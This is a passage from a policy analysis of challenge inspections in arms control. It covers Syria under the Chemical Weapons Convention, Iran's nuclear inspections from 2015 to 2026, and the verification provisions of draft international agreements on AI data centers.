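Syria comes closest to the situation negotiators designed the challenge inspection for. It joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus that killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. But chemical attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, and in April 2018 the OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

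On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Seventy-six hit the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

The OPCW had inspected Barzah twice in 2017, under a special decision of the Executive Council, and reported nothing suspicious. The first visit was a weak test because Syria had more than five weeks' notice and the inspectors did not see every area. Syria learned of the visit on 19 January, postponed it for security reasons and let the inspectors in on 25 February.

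Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah before bombing it. They knew enough to target individual buildings, so they could also have specified an inspection perimeter. Syria would have had 12 hours' notice, and inspectors would have watched the exits. The request could have relied on the thousands of videos of the chemical attacks that were already public instead of secret sources. At least 12 Council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, one more than the number needed to prevent the Council from blocking an inspection. If Syria had refused, all the member states would have seen it break an explicit obligation.

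Several objections to this are persuasive. Barzah was a poor place to look for chlorine, which is not on the Convention's schedules and has many legal uses. Scientists there said they worked on medicines, and a pharmaceutical laboratory can have an innocent reason to keep chlorine. Inspectors would have had to show that somebody intended it for weapons, and Syria could have pressed to limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals, which would have excluded chlorine.

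Syria could also have stalled by proposing a much wider perimeter and using the full 108 hours, although Greengarden expects that it would have proposed a narrower one, which Part X does not allow. Syria could easily have blamed a delay on the war. Other OPCW inspectors who went to Syria that April to investigate the Douma attack could not enter the town until almost a week after they arrived, because it was too dangerous.

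Syria was also already under an order from the UN Security Council. Resolution 2118 of September 2013 required it to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site, and threatened measures under Chapter VII if it did not comply. On paper, this was more than a challenge inspection could offer. But when the United States and its allies later proposed sanctions over chemical attacks, Russia and China vetoed them, and a challenge inspection would not have supplied the missing penalty.

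The three governments also wanted to punish the attack quickly, which no inspection could have done. A host that used all the time it was allowed would have made the process last more than eight days from the first notice, and a report would have taken up to another month. Greengarden's argument therefore supports a challenge inspection of Barzah in 2016 or 2017, when the Council chose scheduled visits instead, better than it supports one in place of the missile strikes of April 2018.

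### Why nobody has asked

The most common explanation is that a request amounts to a public accusation. Tucker's workshop thought that many governments would take it as a "slap in the face" if private talks had not come first. Each year without a request makes a first request more dramatic and raises the expectation that it will uncover something. These concerns may well deter a government with a minor doubt about a friendly country, but they don't explain the cases of Iran, Cuba and Syria, whose accusers had already gone public and still avoided having their accusations tested.

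A challenge inspection could hurt an accuser even if the accusation were true. A guilty host might remove most of the evidence during the five days' warning, and a report that found nothing would help it claim innocence. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, made a similar point about investigations in Syria, where Russia would have had "ammunition" against the OPCW if the organisation had found nothing. The Convention sets no limit on the number of requests, so a state could try again, but it would have to explain why a second inspection should turn out differently. If the accuser was wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, the embarrassment would be greater. An unchecked accusation keeps much of its political use, which may be why Cuba was content to leave its own untested.

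A more specific worry is that a request could expose intelligence sources. If the requesting state tells the team which building matters and why, the host may work out where the information came from. The requesting state can choose to disclose less, but a vague request gives inspectors little to go on, and workshop participants thought a vague mandate was one of the two most likely reasons for an inconclusive result. The risk to sources is a plausible reason for American caution over Iran, but a much weaker one for Syria, where so much of the evidence was public.

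A challenged state can also retaliate with a request of its own, and the United States has many sensitive sites. Greengarden suggests that several states should make a request together, and expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. But blocking it would take the same 31 votes, and Greengarden argues that the Council is very unlikely to block the original request. The retaliatory request would therefore probably go ahead too, provided at least 11 Council members did not vote against it.

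An inspected state's powerful allies cannot veto the inspection, but they can prevent a finding or a penalty afterwards. A government that foresees this has less reason to request an inspection. Trapp describes the OPCW's governing bodies as polarized since the attacks in Syria and Salisbury, which makes it harder to collect the 28 votes needed for a finding.

Gentler tools work better for most problems. Under Article IX, one party can ask another to explain a suspicious situation, and the party asked must answer within ten days. A party can also take the question to the Executive Council, which may ask for a group of experts to study the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the party can call for a special session of the Conference. The Technical Secretariat makes technical assistance visits to governments that ask for help, and it investigates alleged attacks. The standing fact-finding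 mission it created for Syria in 2014 concluded that the chemical used in Douma contained reactive chlorine.

Many of the early breaches were administrative. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the parties' initial declarations were still missing. According to Trapp, the OPCW avoided calling such failures non-compliance and offered advice and training, which over time produced measurable progress. A challenge inspection would have made no sense in these cases, so the absence of requests partly reflects good judgment.

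The gentler tools are much less suited to finding a hidden weapons plant. The fact-finding mission in Syria had a mandate to establish whether chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them or where they came from. The UN Security Council set up a separate body to identify those responsible. That body found that Syria had carried out attacks, and Russia then vetoed an extension of its mandate. A request for clarification gives a guilty state ten days' warning before it has to answer.

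China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all such consultations before it requests a challenge inspection. But the convention says only that parties "should, whenever possible" try to clarify matters first, "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. The European Union has pointed out that negotiators deliberately weakened an earlier draft, which said that parties "shall" make every effort to do so. Even so, a state that skipped the consultations would have to defend its choice during an already tense dispute.

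No single explanation covers every case, but in most of them the requesting state alone would harm its diplomatic relations and risk exposing its sources and provoking retaliation, while all 193 parties would share the benefit of a credible inspection system. Each government therefore has reason to hope that another will go first. The IAEA avoids this problem with complementary access because its own staff decide when to request it, which they do more than a hundred times a year. Some of the draft AI agreements would avoid it by having certain inspections start automatically.

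### A dead right or a deterrent?

In 2002, participants in Tucker's workshop already considered the first request "long overdue", and some officials and analysts feared that the right to request an inspection would soon lose all credibility. On this view, a government planning a secret plant would see that no state requested an inspection even of Syria, and conclude that no state would request one on its own territory either.

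Bolton and others have defended the right to request an inspection as a deterrent. The owners of a secret plant cannot rule out a request, so they have to plan for inspectors at the gates within about two days. This might lead them to keep the plant small, avoid storing finished weapons or give up the idea. A deterrent that worked perfectly would also result in no requests, so the lack of requests does not by itself count against this view.

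The rest of the public record doesn't settle whether the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations. By about 2018 the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 97 percent of the chemical weapons that states had declared, but challenge inspections are aimed at weapons they did not declare. The right failed to deter at least one government, Syria's. That government also kept using chemical weapons after American missile strikes in 2017, so its case may be weak evidence of how more cautious governments would behave.

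Better evidence may exist in government archives. Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have let OPCW teams visit suspected sites. If documents show that Assad's officials dispersed chemicals or limited production because they feared a challenge inspection, then the right to request one had some effect even in Syria. If the officials never discussed the possibility, or dismissed it, that would support the pessimists. Other governments' files might show that a private threat to request an inspection once led a state to correct its declaration, a success that would not appear in any public count of inspections.

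Practice inspections are weaker evidence of deterrence. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held them by 2002, and the American military ran one at a base in South Carolina as late as 2019. These governments evidently thought a real request was possible. But they were preparing mainly to protect legitimate secrets, so the exercises don't show that a government with illegal weapons would fear an inspection.

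The most direct test would be an actual request, especially if the host refused it and the other parties had to respond. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that one or two inspections a year would be healthy, since regular use would make each one less of an accusation. They also noted that many parties would oppose lowering the threshold for a request, and that an inspection without good grounds could do as much damage as holding none.

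## Iran, 2015 to 2026: negotiated access, restored sanctions and refusal

Governments have tried both imposed and negotiated access in Iran. From 2006, the UN Security Council ordered Iran to cooperate with inspectors. It suspended those orders in 2015 in favour of a negotiated deal and restored them in 2025. By late 2026, Iran was admitting inspectors to only one power station.

Iran belongs to the NPT and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it already had to allow the IAEA routine inspections of its declared sites. In 2006 the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and help the IAEA, and then imposed sanctions in several further resolutions when Iran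 did neither. One of these, Resolution 1929 of 2010, required Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to every site, person and document it asked for. Its written terms came close to those for Iraq, but the Council created no special inspectorate and authorised no force, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

### The 24-day rule

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. The text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015). For 15 years Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent and could enrich only at Natanz, where inspectors had daily access. The IAEA would monitor certain centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium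 ore concentrate for 25. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek its ratification later.

For suspected undeclared places, the deal added a procedure with deadlines.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Before day 0, with no time limit | The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation. |
| 0 | If the answer does not satisfy the IAEA, it requests access in writing and gives its reasons. |
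| 0 to 14 | Iran lets inspectors in, or the two sides agree on another way to settle the concern. |
| 14 to 21 | If they have not agreed, the Joint Commission consults. It can decide what Iran must do by consensus or by five votes out of eight. |
| 21 to 24 | Iran carries out the decision. |

Each of the eight participants had one seat on the Joint Commission, and none had a veto. The United States, the European Union and the three European states could together outvote China, Iran and Russia. But an inspection needed five votes, so if China, Iran and Russia were opposed, a single abstention among the other five would have blocked it. The commission could also settle on something less than a visit, because the text only required "necessary means" of resolving the IAEA's concerns.

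The penalty for refusal was the return of the old sanctions, through a procedure usually called snapback. Any participant could complain to the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. France, for example, could complain and then veto that resolution, and neither Russia nor China could stop the sanctions from returning. Permanent members normally use the veto to protect their friends from penalties, but here a veto could bring the penalty back. If Iran had refused an inspection on day 24 and another participant had complained at once, the sanctions could have returned 54 days after the IAEA's request.

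An AI agreement could copy snapback only if its members had a suspended penalty to restore, such as an embargo on chips. Snapback also had a serious flaw, because using it would probably end the access it was supposed to protect. Resolution 2231 noted Iran's declaration that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal.

### Was 24 days too long?

Many American critics had wanted anytime-anywhere access. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed inspections JCPOA provisions for IAEA access to suspicious sites* reports that experts from both parties had urged that inspectors be allowed to visit any Iranian facility without Iran delaying or denying access. Under the outline the negotiators published in April 2015, Iran would have to grant access to suspicious sites. The critics felt that the final text, with its rounds of explanation and consultation, provided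 much less access.

Supporters compared the rule with the weaker rights the IAEA already had, while critics compared it with a right that no major power had granted. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, argued that no other international instrument let the agency force its way into a suspicious site like this, and that refusing after day 24 would itself be a violation. "Force" is too strong a word, since sanctions were the only means of enforcing the rule, but the comparison is otherwise fair. The Additional Protocol still applied, with its 24 hours' notice, and the deal added a time limit on disputes over access, which can drag on indefinitely under the Protocol alone.

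The 24 days that both sides cite leave out part of the delay. The count starts with the request for access, and the exchange of questions and answers before that request has no deadline. The first question would also give Iran a warning, as it would under the Additional Protocol.

How much a 24-day delay would have mattered depends on what Iran wanted to hide. Uranium is hard to clean up. In 2003 Iran put off environmental sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium there. Inspectors would probably still have found traces of a secret enrichment hall after 24 days. But Iran could have removed all evidence of work that didn't involve nuclear material. For example, the deal banned computer simulations of nuclear explosions, and Iran could have moved or erased the files in an afternoon. It could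 also have trucked away machines for making centrifuge parts if they had never touched uranium.

A suspected data center would belong in the second group. On the day of the request, an operator with 1,000 H100 chips could start a run above the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues and finish it before the inspectors were due.

### How Iran withdrew its consent

The deal took effect in January 2016. Iran largely kept to its limits for the next three years, and inspectors had more access there than under any ordinary safeguards agreement. In May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

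The most serious dispute over undeclared places in this period came under the Additional Protocol. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to take samples at two places where it suspected nuclear work in the early 2000s, and Iran refused for about seven months, until late August. Nobody appears to have taken the matter to the Joint Commission under the 24-day rule. The commission's other Western members may have lacked the votes, since without the United States they had four and needed five.

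In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Its parliament had passed a law requiring this unless sanctions relief resumed. Iran had never ratified the protocol, which made it easier to drop. Routine inspections continued under the older safeguards agreement, so the IAEA could still track declared uranium while Iran enriched it to 60 percent, close to the weapons-grade level of roughly 90 percent.

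On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. According to the IAEA's later account, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the agency suspended its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety.

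Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks as its reasons at the time. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that no circumstances allow a state to suspend a safeguards agreement.

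### What the restored sanctions achieved

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They had little time left because Resolution 2231 was due to expire in October. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections of all declared facilities would resume, but the snapback process continued. On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, and only four members were in favour. The earlier resolutions, including the order to give the IAEA access without delay, took effect again at the end of the month.

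Snapback restored the sanctions as its drafters had intended, and Russia and China could not stop it, but it did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran occasionally let them visit some undamaged facilities, but it ended the Cairo agreement in a letter of 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. It is hard to say whether the IAEA would have had more access without the sanctions, because Iran had not yet used the procedures in the Cairo agreement to open a bombed site.

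Sanctions were a weaker threat than in 2015 because Iran had already been under heavy American sanctions since 2018. Russia and China also refused to recognise that the UN sanctions had returned, so Iran could expect some of its main trading partners to ignore them.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities have been hit in this war too, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both could be true if the later damage was small.

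In June 2026 Grossi said that a preliminary deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Iran meant to keep key sites closed until there was a final deal.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again, for non-compliance. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Under the IAEA's statute the Board "shall" report such a finding, but it had put this off three times since June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The governments behind the resolution had already used snapback, and a permanent member of the Council could veto any new penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility"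 in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

In October Grossi told the Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), but Iran did not change its position.

### The position in late 2026

The most important unanswered question is what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, though it has not been able to check.

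Inspectors have never entered Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it shortly before the June 2025 attacks.

Since February 2026 the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) notes that Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 percent. Iran, China and Russia cite these visits as evidence of good faith. The visits help maintain a working relationship, but inspectors learn nothing from them about the missing stockpile.

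In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but it did not accuse Iran of building a weapon. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Satellite images can support that observation, but they cannot show how many canisters of uranium are in a tunnel.

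The report proposed "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return gradually and build confidence towards a wider agreement. This was much less than the Council's resolutions demand. Although a binding order for immediate access was already in force, the IAEA was bargaining for partial access, much as Ekéus had in Baghdad in 1996.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the damaged sites and that his inspectors were ready to go. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News) reports that the four countries also insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

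### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran's simplest argument is that the sites are unsafe. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". The IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for safety in 2025, and American aircraft were still striking Iranian targets in November 2026. But inspectors visited Bushehr during the war, and the IAEA was willing to take the risk elsewhere. Danger could justify postponing a particular visit, but it does not explain why Iran has also withheld written information about its uranium.

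A better explanation for that silence is Iran's fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi suggested on 15 November that the requests were probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. If Iran told the IAEA where the surviving uranium was and the information leaked, its enemies would learn the location of the most valuable target in the country. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that transparency is the surest protection against attack. But in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed declared enrichment plants that the IAEA was inspecting regularly.

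Governments could raise the same objection to AI inspections. An inventory of a country's data centers, with their layouts and power supplies, would help anyone planning to disable them. During a crisis, a government might stop inspections for this reason even if it had complied with every limit.

Iran has also set political conditions. In a joint statement in November, Iran, China and Russia said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks stopped, the threats ended and Iran received credible assurances that neither would recur. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* carries the text, as relayed by Iranian media. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand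 inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but Iran evidently wants him to condemn the attackers as well.

These conditions have no basis in the safeguards agreement. They suggest that Iran also regards access as something to trade. President Masoud Pezeshkian treated it that way in September, when he offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. A state under attack has little else to offer, so it may withhold access even if it has nothing to hide.

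### Why access failed

One reading is that access failed because it rested on Iran's consent. Iran applied the Additional Protocol only provisionally and stopped when its parliament told it to. It had resisted inspectors over the two sites in 2020, well before the bombing, and its failure to explain the uranium traces led to the non-compliance finding. It also enriched far more uranium to 60 percent than any plausible civilian need required. On this view, the attacks completed a withdrawal already well advanced, and only an inspection right that Iran could not revoke would have survived.

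But such a right existed under the Security Council's orders, which Iran could not lawfully suspend and which it disobeyed both before 2015 and after September 2025. The negotiated deal required less than Resolution 1929 had, yet it obtained far more. The comparison is imperfect because the Council issued its orders when relations were already bad, while governments signed the deal when both sides wanted one. Still, it does not support the idea that an order would have held where an agreement failed.

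Iraq admitted inspectors mainly when doing so might avert an attack. Israel and the United States attacked Iran while inspectors were still in the country, so readmitting them did not look like a way to prevent another attack. This weakens the argument that imposed access failed in Iran because the Council never backed its orders with force, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq.

The other reading is that inspectors lost access because the bargain collapsed. Iran gave the widest access while it was getting sanctions relief, cut it back after losing the relief, and closed its main sites after they were bombed. A defect in the inspection terms explains the timing of the large losses less well, because the terms were the same in 2017, when Iran honoured them, and in 2021, when it stopped.

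This account leaves some things unexplained. Iran waited almost three years after the American withdrawal before it dropped the Additional Protocol, perhaps because it hoped that Europe would make up for the lost trade or that the next American president would return to the deal. Its duty to accept routine inspections came from the NPT, decades before the 2015 bargain, and did not depend on sanctions relief. The work it was reluctant to explain in 2020 dated from long before the deal, so it might have been just as reluctant even if the bargain had held.

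The evidence favours the second reading for the loss of access since June 2025, and the first for the narrower disputes over old, undeclared work. A clearer test may come if the war ends. Eslami has said that Iran has no objection to inspectors returning to all its nuclear facilities, as before the war, according to Savage Minds' newsletter article *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. If Iran received the assurances it wants and then let the IAEA count its uranium, that would be strong evidence that the danger and the broken bargain had kept inspectors out. If Iran instead set a new condition, the case that its right to refuse was the cause would be much stronger.

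## Inspecting data centers: what the draft AI agreements ask for

An inspector can learn a lot about a data center's hardware in a day, but much less about what that hardware has been computing. The draft AI agreements, all written by researchers rather than governments, therefore combine visits with permanent monitoring. They differ mainly in who decides when a visit happens and how much inspectors have to prove during it.

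### What an inspector could check

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | The declared chips are in the building on the day of the visit. | Whether the owner has more chips elsewhere |
| Power and cooling | Roughly how many chips could be running | Whether they are training a model or, say, simulating the climate |
| Cabling | Whether the chips can exchange data fast enough to train a large model together | Whether they have done so, or whether someone will rewire them later |
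| Walls, floors and pipes | Whether the building has rooms, electricity or cooling that the owner has not explained | Whether there is a second site |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened a rack or moved chips since the last visit | What the chips in an untouched rack are computing |

Inspectors could check for missing chips by opening a random sample of servers. Suppose a site declares 12,500 servers with eight chips each, or 100,000 chips in total, and the operator has secretly emptied 125 servers to equip a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. If inspectors open 300 servers at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is empty. Ten inspectors who each spent ten minutes on a server would need about five hours. The operator could fill the gaps with broken chips, so inspectors would also have to switch some chips on. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also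 count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction.

Power readings are useful for checking how many chips a site has declared. An H100 needs roughly a kilowatt, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, so if a site with 10,000 declared chips drew 14 megawatts, inspectors would want to know what was using the other four. It might be inefficient cooling or 4,000 undeclared chips. However, Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

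Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could leave a site able to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Inspectors could check the cables by eye and seal them.

Between visits, inspectors would depend on seals and cameras. This method is well established: Scher and colleagues quote figures of more than 1,400 IAEA surveillance cameras and 23,000 IAEA seals at nuclear facilities. But IAEA-grade cameras are not commercially available, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of how to track exported American chips. The study suggests using an ordinary security camera with some built-in tamper protection, but found no information on whether the camera marks its pictures with the time and place. Without such marks, an operator might be able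 to replay old footage.

Governments already supervise some private businesses constantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are there. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, which makes them much easier to accept than inspectors from a rival power.

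### The draft treaty's challenge inspection

The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft treats declared and undeclared sites very differently.

Monitoring at declared sites is continuous. Each state has 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and to register the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. If the monitors cannot establish that the chips are doing permitted work, the operator must switch them off, so missing evidence hurts the host more than the inspectors.

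An undeclared cluster above the 16-chip limit is itself a violation. This makes inspecting a suspected site much simpler, because inspectors only have to find the chips, not prove what the chips computed. The State Department made a similar argument for a total ban in the INF talks.

Article X of the draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a version of the treaty with nearly the same article but a different voting rule.

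| Feature | Article X of the MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any party may ask for an inspection, and the Executive Council may propose one itself. | Any party may request one. |
| Stop | The Council must approve it, by consensus in the paper and by a majority in the web version. | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to block it within 12 hours. |
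| Places | Any suspected site | Any place |
| Notice | The host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's call. Officials may watch the site meanwhile and search people and vehicles leaving it. | The host can delay entry to an undeclared site for up to five days. Inspectors may search vehicles but not people. |
| Withholding | Article X has no rules on shrouding. Inspectors may pass on only what bears on the agreement. | The host may use managed access. |
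| Refusal | The Council may demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, including the use of force. | The member states may restrict the host's rights or refer the case to the UN Security Council. |

The draft requires much faster access than the chemical weapons rule, and one day is probably soon enough at a hidden site. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 23 days for a run above the draft's limit, so inspectors would have a fair chance of arriving during one. If the operator erased every disk before they arrived, the chips would still be there, because moving 125 servers past people searching every truck is much harder than deleting files.

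The weak point is the first few hours. Unless the accusing state already has officials nearby, the trucks could leave before anyone reaches the gate. An employee could also send the trained model over the internet, since Article X does not mention network connections.

The 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for the inspection, and Article X sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If the accusing state first asks for an explanation under Article XI, the accused state has five days to answer.

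The draft's greatest weakness is the vote on inspections. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and nothing in Article X excludes an accused state from the decision. If the United States suspected a warehouse in China, China could block the inspection by withholding its consent. The web version requires only a majority, but with two members that still means both. The majority rule would make a difference only once the Council had grown. With five members, for example, three could approve an inspection over the accused state's objections. Until then, the United States and China could jointly inspect anyone else, but either could block an inspection of itself, which it could not do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

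The accused state must also approve the individual inspectors. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors. If both governments had agreed on these lists beforehand, they would avoid arguments over names during a crisis.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly. They expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence. The draft forbids parties to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, so camouflaging a data center's cooling plant could itself be a violation.

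Article XII makes refusing an inspection riskier. It lets any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. The Council reviews such an action but does not have to approve it in advance. The United States could therefore attack a Chinese building under this article without China's consent, which it would need for an inspection.

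This might make an accused government prefer inspection, as the threat of attack sometimes did in Iraq. But threatening China would be far more dangerous than threatening Iraq was, because China has nuclear weapons. An attacker could also misread a refusal to be inspected, as governments did with Iraq. Scher and colleagues say openly that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable. Iran similarly fears that telling inspectors where its uranium is would make it easier to attack.

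Article X also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory. That is close to New START's quota of 18, but New START's inspectors visited listed bases. If analysts found 200 suspicious buildings in a country and one held a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. Good intelligence would improve the odds considerably, and the Council can raise the cap.

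### Inspections that start without an accuser

An inspection right that requires both an accusation and a vote could go unused, as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention has. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed that some inspections be triggered by computing data, so that no government would have to accuse another. The proposal came from a two-day research event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The centre's database lists 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

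In the database, multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for treaties between two states. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and uses visits as a backup.

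The counts show what governments have agreed to, not what caught violators. They are also hard to apply to an agreement that has many members but depends mainly on two. The two versions of the MIRI treaty handle this differently. In the web version, an international agency's officials carry out challenge inspections, while the paper leaves most inspection to the member states and has a technical body coordinate them.

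The Uppsala proposal has three parts:

- A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with any readings that operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and other visits when the data looked odd or a state asked.
- Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

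The third part would remove both the accuser and the vote, but its value depends on how often it raises false alarms. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. If the network checked 1,000 sites once a month and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the innocent ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms a month, or 600 a year. If one site were breaking the rules, only about one in 50 alarms that month would be genuine.

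Requiring two signals to agree, such as power use and network traffic, would cut false alarms to two or three a month if each signal were wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated. However, an unusual but legal job would probably disturb both signals. The organisation could also ask the operator for an explanation before sending inspectors, as the IAEA does under the Additional Protocol, although this would warn a guilty operator.

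A moderate number of false alarms might even be useful, since each visit would seem less like an accusation if visits were frequent. Random visits would have the same effect without requiring an alarm.

A more serious problem is that the host controls much of the data. An operator who breaks the rules will not report honest readings, and a government that protects the operator can alter the electricity figures. A hidden site sends no readings at all. Automatic triggers would therefore work best at known data centers in countries that mostly cooperate, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would still be better for a suspicious warehouse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work, and governments would probably bargain over it as hard as they did over inspection quotas.

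### Plans that rely less on visits

Baker and colleagues give inspectors a smaller part. They describe six largely separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would mainly get the technical devices into buildings and make sure nobody interfered with them. The human layers could be ready soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

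In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that states could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a facility that both sides had checked and could trust with sensitive calculations. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which makes their optimism about the longer term somewhat more credible.

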